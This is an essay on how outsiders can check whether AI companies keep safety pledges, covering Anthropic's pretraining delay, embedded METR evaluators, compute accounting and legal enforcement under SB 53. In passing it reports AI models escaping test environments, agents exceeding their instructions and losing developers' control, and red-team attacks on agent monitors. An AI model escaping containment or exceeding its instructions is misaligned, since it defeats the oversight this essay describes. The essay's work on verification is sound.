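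Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also had new shareholders to consider when it chose to delay its next product. It announced the decision 11 days after its stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

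Some readers wondered whether Anthropic had given up anything. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. A third thought Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for so small a gain.

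The replies are reasonable but address a slightly different worry. Anthropic could have told the truth about postponing the run, leaving employees nothing to expose, and still have lost very little if its researchers had plenty of other work for the same computers.

Anthropic had also slowed some work earlier in the year. After its models escaped from test environments run by outside partners, it moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused nonessential training, according to 北京商报. Moving engineers away from products is an obvious sacrifice. Amodei claims that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company in the near term,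 but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it had little choice.

### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, ran Anthropic's measures through its own model of how AI research speeds up. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" matches the best human researchers and can fully automate AI research. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work.

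| Measure | Main assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to the AI researcher, about 4 weeks to white-collar automation |
| 60-to-90-day wait | In force from January 2027, for every incremental improvement | About 2 months to the AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to white-collar automation |

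The pretraining delay lasts at least 42 days but pushes dangerous capabilities back by only about 5 to 7% of that, probably because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. They can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models to help, so the big pretraining run in January will use a better training recipe. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay to dangerous capabilities.

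A waiting period slows the process that worries Amodei most, in which each model speeds up work on the next. Because the wait repeats with every new model, the lost time accumulates, so a 14-day wait can slow progress more than a single six-week delay. But the estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that Anthropic keeps to it for the whole period of rapid progress, and the company has promised only an experiment. The figures for the longer wait rest on an assumption Lifland himself calls generous, since a law would probably not be in force by January or cover every small improvement.

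All these numbers are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of a process that nobody has yet seen from start to finish. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China, and it thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. By that standard, any voluntary delay by one company will look tiny. Its comparison between the measures is still useful to people who reject its timelines, because it suggests that the announcement with the bigger headline number had the smaller effect.

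The figure of two or three days also doesn't measure whether the delay achieved what Anthropic said it was for. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal and better aligned, the delay will have been worth more than its effect on the calendar. Anthropic could show some of this in the system card and the next Risk Report by stating which standards the model would have failed in November and now meets.

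## How can outsiders tell whether a pledge is being kept?

Anthropic's announcement of its six-week delay left outsiders with little to check. They could save a copy of the promise to detect changes to its text, watch for the next model's release to detect changes in the company's visible conduct, and hope that an employee would speak up if the company was secretly breaking the promise. Detecting hidden breaches requires separate methods because a company can leave its text alone and behave well in public while breaking the pledge inside its data centers.

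### Comparing the text

Companies usually publish a policy at a fixed web address and replace the old version when they revise it. If they don't keep the old version online, readers need an archive such as the Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. The archive copies most pages only occasionally, so it can show only that a change happened sometime between its last copy of the old text and its first copy of the new one.

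With both versions in hand, a program can mark every word that the company added or deleted. The reader still has to work out which changes matter. Take an invented clause:

- **Old:** "We will not release a model that crosses the threshold until the required safeguards are in place and an outside reviewer has confirmed that they work."
- **New:** "We will not release a model that clearly crosses the threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place and we will seek outside review of whether they work."

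| Old words | New words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| crosses | clearly crosses | An ambiguous test result no longer blocks a release. |
| the required safeguards | appropriate safeguards | The company picks the safeguards case by case. |
| an outside reviewer has confirmed that they work | we will seek outside review of whether they work | The company can release the model before the review ends, or after a bad one. |

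The new clause is one word longer than the old one and could easily pass for a clarification. One good test is to look for a case that the old text forbids and the new text allows. If a reviewer reported that the safeguards don't work, the old clause would forbid the release, but the new one would allow it because the company had sought a review and still considered its safeguards appropriate. The pledge is therefore weaker.

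Comparing only a pledge's main clause between versions misses changes made elsewhere in the document. A company can leave the clause intact and raise the threshold in an appendix. The reader has to compare the whole document, including definitions and footnotes. Anthropic's broader escape clause of 2024, for example, was in a footnote.

Public trackers save readers some of this work. METR's *Updates* page links to a list of AI companies' published safety policies and to a comparison of their common elements, which METR last revised in December 2025. Such a list shows who has a policy, but somebody still has to notice when a company deletes a sentence. The Intercept took two days to notice that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses, and the change might have gone unnoticed for much longer if no reporter had been watching that page.

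### What visible conduct can show

Release dates are the easiest evidence to confirm, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. Comparing the release date of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the date of its safety report showed that Google had released the model before publishing the report. But release dates are only useful for checking promises about deployment. A company that has promised not to train a model can train it, use it internally for a year and never release it.

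A system card is a developer's own report on one model. It lists the tests the company says it ran and the safeguards it applied. Outside graders rely heavily on these cards. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, answers a question about how Anthropic acquires training data by quoting the system card for Claude 4. If a card reports that a model crossed a threshold, readers can check whether the promised safeguards followed, but they can't tell from the card whether the company ran another test and left out the result.

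Anthropic's Risk Reports cover more, but readers still see an argument written by the company. METR, which also had access to non-public material, checked the February 2026 report's case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though that doesn't mean the risk was high. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version in response.

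In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The policy's threshold was roughly a factor of two, so outsiders reading the public report could not have known that Anthropic had doubts about whether it was still below the threshold.

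Incident disclosures are most convincing when a victim can confirm them, as Hugging Face could. They have become common. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that a new case of AI agents exceeding their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. But ranking companies by how many incidents they disclose would be a mistake, because a company with good monitoring finds more of its own failures than a careless one does, and a company that reports none may not have looked for any.

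### How seismometers detect nuclear tests

Of the hidden activities that arms control covers, nuclear testing is the easiest for outsiders to detect. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which sends out strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces relatively more shear and surface waves. Analysts compare the strength of these waves to tell the two apart, and use the arrival times at several stations to locate the source.

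The test-ban treaty provides for a monitoring network of 321 stations, 170 of them seismic. The rest pick up sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Radioactive xenon leaking from an underground test can confirm that the explosion was nuclear. In 2006, when the network was still incomplete, its seismic stations detected North Korea's first test, with a yield of less than a kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). A station in Canada picked up xenon from the test about two weeks later.

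The network's designers aimed to detect a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world. The treaty organization now puts the threshold at about 500 tons, and stations close to a test site can detect much smaller events. In hard rock, a 1-kiloton explosion registers at about magnitude 4.5, and cutting the yield by a factor of ten lowers the magnitude by about 0.75. An explosion of 10 tons, the yield the United States alleges for the Chinese event of 2020, would therefore register at about magnitude 3. More than 100,000 earthquakes of that size or larger occur every year. A large underground cavity can also muffle the signal by a factor of up to about 70, so a 1-kiloton test could look like one of about 14 tons.

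Seismic monitoring has a blind spot, but experts know roughly how big it is. A government can't expect to test a new type of large warhead at full yield without being noticed. Monitoring also doesn't require the suspected country's cooperation, because seismic waves cross borders and any state with seismometers can record them.

### What could play that part for AI?

Training an AI model doesn't send out a signal like that, but it requires many specialized chips, a lot of electricity and people who know what the chips are doing. Most proposals for verification start from one of these.

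*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification that governments could combine. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper covers only AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips, and it warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology.

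**Computing-power accounting** tracks chips a little like nuclear material. If inspectors know how many chips a company has and what they were doing, they can calculate an upper limit on what it could have trained in secret. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, more than ten times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. But the records are scattered among chipmakers, cloud providers and AI companies, and no independent body has a complete set. Smuggled chips would be missing from these records. The limit also becomes less informative every year, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power.

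Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere already use satellite photographs, building permits and cooling equipment to estimate how much power a data center can draw, and from that roughly how many chips it can run. This makes a very large new data center hard to hide, but it doesn't show what the chips are computing. If Anthropic uses its computers for other work during its six-week delay, the buildings will look the same from above as they would during a training run.

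**Chip-based reporting** could in principle fill that gap. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector could later check whether the snapshots match the training runs that the company declared. This is the closest of these methods to a seismometer for AI, but it is also the least ready. The chips would have to resist tampering by owners who keep them in locked buildings, and companies already own millions of chips without the feature. Reporting a chip's location is easier, and Nvidia built optional software for this in 2025, but an inspector can't tell what a chip is doing from the country it is in.

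**Whistleblowers** can expose a broken pledge without any new technology. The West learned how big the Soviet germ weapons program was from a defector. A large secret training run would involve many people, some of whom may have joined the company because of its promises. But employees often hold shares, have signed secrecy agreements and may not know enough about other teams' work to recognize a breach. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff could lose their shares under their exit agreements if they criticized the company. Outsiders also can't predict when someone will come forward. The Soviet defector did so 14 years after the treaty banning such weapons took effect.

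**Audits** are also possible now, at least for procedures. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire external auditors by December 31. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises can reveal weaknesses in a company's controls, but they are less suited to showing that it kept a promise all year, because they last only a few weeks.

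### How much should silence reassure anyone?

Outsiders usually see no sign of a breach. How strongly that suggests the pledge is being kept depends on how likely they would have been to see a breach if one had happened.

Suppose an observer is 70% confident that a company is keeping its pledge. If it is, no sign of a breach will appear in a given year 95% of the time (the other 5% are false alarms). If the company is breaking the pledge, it will still get through the year without any sign 60% of the time. After a quiet year, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it kept the pledge as

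(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.665 / 0.845 ≈ 0.79.

A year of silence has raised the observer's confidence by only nine points. If inspectors could get inside and would miss a breach only 10% of the time, the 0.60 would become 0.10, and the same silence would raise the observer's confidence to 0.665 / 0.695, or about 0.96.

| Monitoring | Chance of silence if the company breaks the pledge | Belief in the pledge after silence | Belief in the pledge after a warning sign |
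|---|---|---|---|
| Without inspection | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| With inspection | 10% | 96% | 11% |

These numbers are made up, but the effect doesn't depend on the exact values. Without inspection, the observer would need about five quiet years in a row to become as confident as after one quiet year with inspection. Even that assumes each year brings a fresh chance of discovery, but a company that hid something last year can probably hide it the same way again. Five years would also be far too slow to deter cheating, since mutual restraint survives only if violations are detected quickly.

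### METR's team inside Anthropic

Embedding an evaluator in a company is an attempt to get that lower figure for AI. In September 2026 Amodei described the evaluator's job as verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess how models are trained and how the finished models behave. This is therefore the only method in use that could directly check a promise such as the six-week delay.

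On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person team from METR had started work. The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on these risks.

METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. But Anthropic decides what falls into each category, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

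Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals, along with some government money, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept a significant amount of free use of the companies' models, which it would otherwise have to buy.

Two other evaluators are SecureBio, a nonprofit that examines chemical and biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, which will test models and their safeguards. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to bring Claude to its clients. Anthropic's own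 standard is that an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company it evaluates, and METR meets that standard much more clearly than Accenture does.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power. A bank can't remove its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to change. No law requires Anthropic to host METR, so Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement at any time. METR could also leave, and resigning publicly might be its strongest sanction.

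### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Outside evaluations achieve little if companies ignore the problems they find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies responded to such findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and counted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

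They classified 211 of these as bad news about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the researchers found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access would have counted if the company had linked it to the finding. Forty of the 211 findings had influenced government policy in some way, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

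Companies may have fixed some of the 86% of problems that the study counted as getting no response, because it would miss a fix that a company didn't announce or didn't credit to the person who found the flaw. Explaining a fix can help attackers, but if companies repair flaws silently, outsiders can't tell which companies repair them. Companies could easily improve this by answering every serious finding in public, even if only to say that they disagree.

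Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology also thinks outside testers can't change companies' behavior without other tools, such as mandatory fixes and a way to tell outsiders about failed checks (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The Belfer study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, transportation and finance, and recommends borrowing their formal procedures for access, repair and follow-up.

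### Secrecy

Some of the most useful evidence about AI risk is also commercially valuable, so companies can have legitimate reasons to keep it secret. In its November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This redaction right was broader than the predefined categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because the two had agreed on this assessment separately. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

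That is a better reason for withholding evidence than embarrassment, since publishing methods for faster AI research would undermine pacing. But the public still has to take METR's word. METR tried to reduce this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

An evaluator can also judge whether a company's redactions are justified. METR (2026) did this for the five redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought that publishing the missing passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about one of them. It also found that one passage labeled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. That is a small correction, but a company that expects someone to check its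 labels is less able to use them to hide bad news.

### Security and cost

Every outsider with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on publicly available models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that nobody got any sensitive information, but called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. It also tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing feedback from outside experts. Having evaluators work on Anthropic's laptops in its offices should reduce the risk, because fewer secrets have to leave the building.

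Outside evaluators are probably held back less by a lack of money than by a lack of staff. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which is tiny compared with what a frontier company spends on computing power. But its website lists fewer than 30 technical staff. Placing six at each of the accord's six signatories would take 36 people, more than METR has, and leave nobody for its other research. The work also requires scarce skills. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are assessing and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Solaiman added that testing a model without the software around it can mislead, because good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

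### Evaluators who depend on the companies

METR needs AI companies' permission to do much of its work, which affects what it publishes even without a veto. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses several compromises. METR gave companies the option of dropping out without anyone being told. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

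METR has acknowledged that some of its staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks that METR is too small and that Anthropic can revoke, at its discretion, any authority METR has. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that skeptics in the industry consider METR's ties to Anthropic disqualifying.

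Gyges published this criticism a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of it, but not the point about revocable access. METR has also criticized Anthropic's reports in public, and METR's technical staff now includes Ryan Greenblatt, who complained in 2025 that Anthropic had weakened its security standard at the last minute.

In the Bayesian example, suppose inspectors would discover 90% of breaches, but half of their discoveries never reach the public because of redactions, the inspectors' caution or their wish to be invited back. A company that breaks its pledge would then have a 55% chance of getting through the year without a public sign of the breach. A quiet year would raise the observer's confidence that the pledge is being kept from 70% to only about 80%, barely more than the 79% it would reach without any inspectors.

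Independent funding and a legal right of access would reduce the pressure on embedded evaluators to stay quiet. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support these evaluators, including their funding, access and independence, so it will be proposing rules for its own inspectors.

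## When does a voluntary statement become legally binding?

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, but courts and regulators can sometimes enforce a statement that nobody forced its maker to make.

### France's promise to stop atmospheric tests

In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand each sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, to end its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not take part. In June the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia during the case. France held two more series of tests anyway, in 1973 and 1974.

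In 1974, French officials began to say that their atmospheric nuclear tests were ending. In June the French embassy in New Zealand wrote that the coming tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events". On July 25 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing told reporters that this round would be the last. In October the defense minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and agreed that he had not added "in the normal course of events".

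On December 20, the International Court of Justice (1974) held that France had bound itself through its public statements, which left the court nothing to decide. Australia's attorney general had thought the statements fell far short of a promise. Under the court's rule, a state's declaration is binding if the state makes it publicly and intends to bind itself. The intention has to be clear, because judges narrowly interpret statements that limit a state's freedom. The declaration can be spoken or written, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The court based this rule on good faith, since other governments may rely on what a state tells the world.

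Oddly, the judges found a binding promise, although the country it protected did not see one. *Word Made Law*, a commentary on the judgment, suggests that the nuclear powers might have ignored a ruling against them, and says the court chose not to address whether the tests were illegal.

France kept its 1974 promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but it gave up little by doing so because it was ready to test underground. When it resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its 1974 case against France. The court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

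Few other statements of restraint would clearly meet the court's conditions. In 1986 it considered a remark by the president of Mali, who had told a journalist that Mali would accept a commission's decision on its border even if the line ran through its capital. The court held that the remark didn't bind Mali, because Mali and its neighbor could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one. By that reasoning, the 1958 test halt probably didn't bind the three governments, since they were negotiating a treaty at the time.

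China's no-first-use pledge is more likely to be binding because it is public, unconditional and more than 60 years old. But the court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and China, Russia and the United States don't accept it in general.

### What the Helsinki Final Act still does

Governments that don't want to bind themselves can say so in the text. Thirty-five countries signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975, making 60 pages of undertakings on subjects including economic cooperation and human rights. They declared their "determination to act in accordance with" the Act, but added that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. Western delegations also said during the talks that the Act was not a legal commitment.

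In *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977), the lawyer Oscar Schachter argued that states that sign a nonbinding agreement are still not free to act as if it did not exist. A state can't claim compensation when another breaks such an agreement, but the agreement serves as an instruction to each government's officials and gives each government the right to complain about the others' conduct, even on matters that used to be purely domestic.

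A non-binding agreement may also have some indirect legal force through what lawyers call estoppel. Schachter thought that if governments informally agreed how to share out the seats on a UN body, and one of them later challenged the resulting election, the body could reasonably reject the challenge because the others had relied on the agreement.

In 1976, Soviet dissidents founded a group in Moscow to monitor their government's compliance with the Helsinki human rights provisions. The authorities arrested its leaders, but Western governments could now complain by pointing to a promise that Moscow had signed. By 1977, Schachter already saw signs that such monitoring had helped to change some signatories' policies.

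### California's SB 53

On January 1, 2026, California began to hold large AI developers to their own safety frameworks. The law, SB 53, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and uses outside assessors, but the company decides what the thresholds and safeguards are.

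A company may also change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind would now have to give a public reason for a change like the one from "would" to "may" in 2025. The reason doesn't have to be good, though, and the wording seems to let a company act on a new rule for up to 30 days before publishing it.

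SB 53 also settles part of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released weeks before publishing its safety report. Developers must now publish a summary of their risk assessments by the day they release a new frontier model. The law exempts models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but this would be unlikely to cover a public release like Google's.

Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI earns that much in about 20 minutes, based on its reported revenue for the second quarter of 2026. A long breach could involve many violations, but the fine alone is unlikely to stop a company from releasing an important model. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An Assembly committee had also wanted yearly outside audits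 of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030, but the final law does not require them.

The whistleblower protection may do more. If an employee who works on serious safety risks reports a violation to the attorney general, the company is not allowed to punish them for it. An employee who sees the company break its framework can therefore report this as a breach of the law rather than only a broken promise.

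SB 53's rules on incidents are much weaker. Under one provision, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation.

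### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's SB 53. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 code of practice describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the act some other way. Signatories write a safety framework, follow it, and give the European Commission's AI Office their reasons when they change it.

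Breaking the code isn't an offense in itself, but it can be evidence that a company has broken the act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $27 billion, the maximum would be about $810 million.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards its framework required at that level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

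OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also conceded that it had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed that they were ambiguous.

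The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and there is no known public ruling or penalty. OpenAI published its reasoning, so if the Midas Project is right, the company broke its framework openly. If OpenAI is right, it followed the framework but had written it badly.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release and publishing a reason. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly said that SB 53 lets companies change their plans as needed, as long as they don't violate or lie about them.

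### Why Anthropic has a second framework

GovAI notes that Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remains voluntary. If the RSP were Anthropic's official framework under SB 53, a lapse like the late tests of 2024 could lead to a penalty, and the company's lawyers would have good reason to remove every deadline from it. Keeping the documents separate lets Anthropic set ambitious goals in the RSP while limiting its legal commitments to what it is sure it can do.

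The disadvantage is that readers may assume the state can enforce the RSP, the better-known document. California probably can't penalize Anthropic just for missing a target in it. But SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic falsely said it had followed the RSP, the attorney general could still sue, unless Anthropic made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

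### When a broken promise counts as deception

Older laws against deceiving consumers apply even to promises a company makes voluntarily. In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking privacy promises it had made voluntarily. Facebook settled by accepting a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

Deception law works better against false descriptions than against abandoned plans. If a company says "we test our models in sealed environments," investigators can check whether that was true when the company said it. But a company that says "we will pause if the model is dangerous" and changes its mind two years later has not necessarily lied, because it may have meant it at the time.

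California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, relies mainly on statements of the second kind. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain the models. The state alleges these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. It is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and the complaint's title page does not cite SB 53.

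According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. Leaving out the rest could be deceptive if OpenAI's public statements made such incidents seem rarer than they were, but it is not automatically so. No court has ruled on any of this.

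The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. That is far less than the $1 million in SB 53, but California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. Counted that way, a million misled users would mean up to $2.5 billion.

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, alleging in part that they falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe, Action News Jax reported. That case is more about harm to users than promises of restraint. The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, but it has not publicly accused either company of making a false promise.

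### Promises to investors

Securities law applies the same idea to people who buy a company's shares. Investors can sue over a false statement if it was important enough to affect their decision to invest and they lost money because of it. If the statement was in the documents for a public share offering, they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic has faced this risk since it went public in November 2026.

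Massey Energy, an American coal company, had told investors that safety was a priority and that its accident record was better than the industry average. In 2010 an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people, and the share price fell. A federal judge allowed shareholders to sue over the safety statements, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. Courts often dismiss vague claims such as "we care about safety", but some of Massey's claims were specific enough to check, which helped the shareholders' case.

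But securities law protects investors' money. If an AI company secretly dropped a safeguard it had promised, released a model sooner and made a large profit, its shareholders might have no loss to sue over, however much danger the public was in. They would have a much better case if the breach came out after an accident.

### Does the law make companies promise less?

All these laws give a company a reason to keep its promises, but also a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer that falls short of its own demanding framework can break the law even if it does more for safety than a rival that promised almost nothing. A cautious lawyer would replace "will" with "may", remove numbers and deadlines, and warn investors that the policy could change.

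There is little evidence so far that California's SB 53 caused the main retreats. Google DeepMind and OpenAI loosened their frameworks months before the law passed. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment eight weeks after the law took effect, but it blamed competition, and its legal duties were already in a separate document. The law may have a stronger effect on promises that companies haven't made yet, but that effect is much harder to observe.

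Legislators can limit the damage by setting a minimum. The EU's code requires signatories to address four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, whatever their own policies cover. OpenAI, for example, covers manipulation in its compliance document but not in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework must discuss but sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can comply by following a weak framework.
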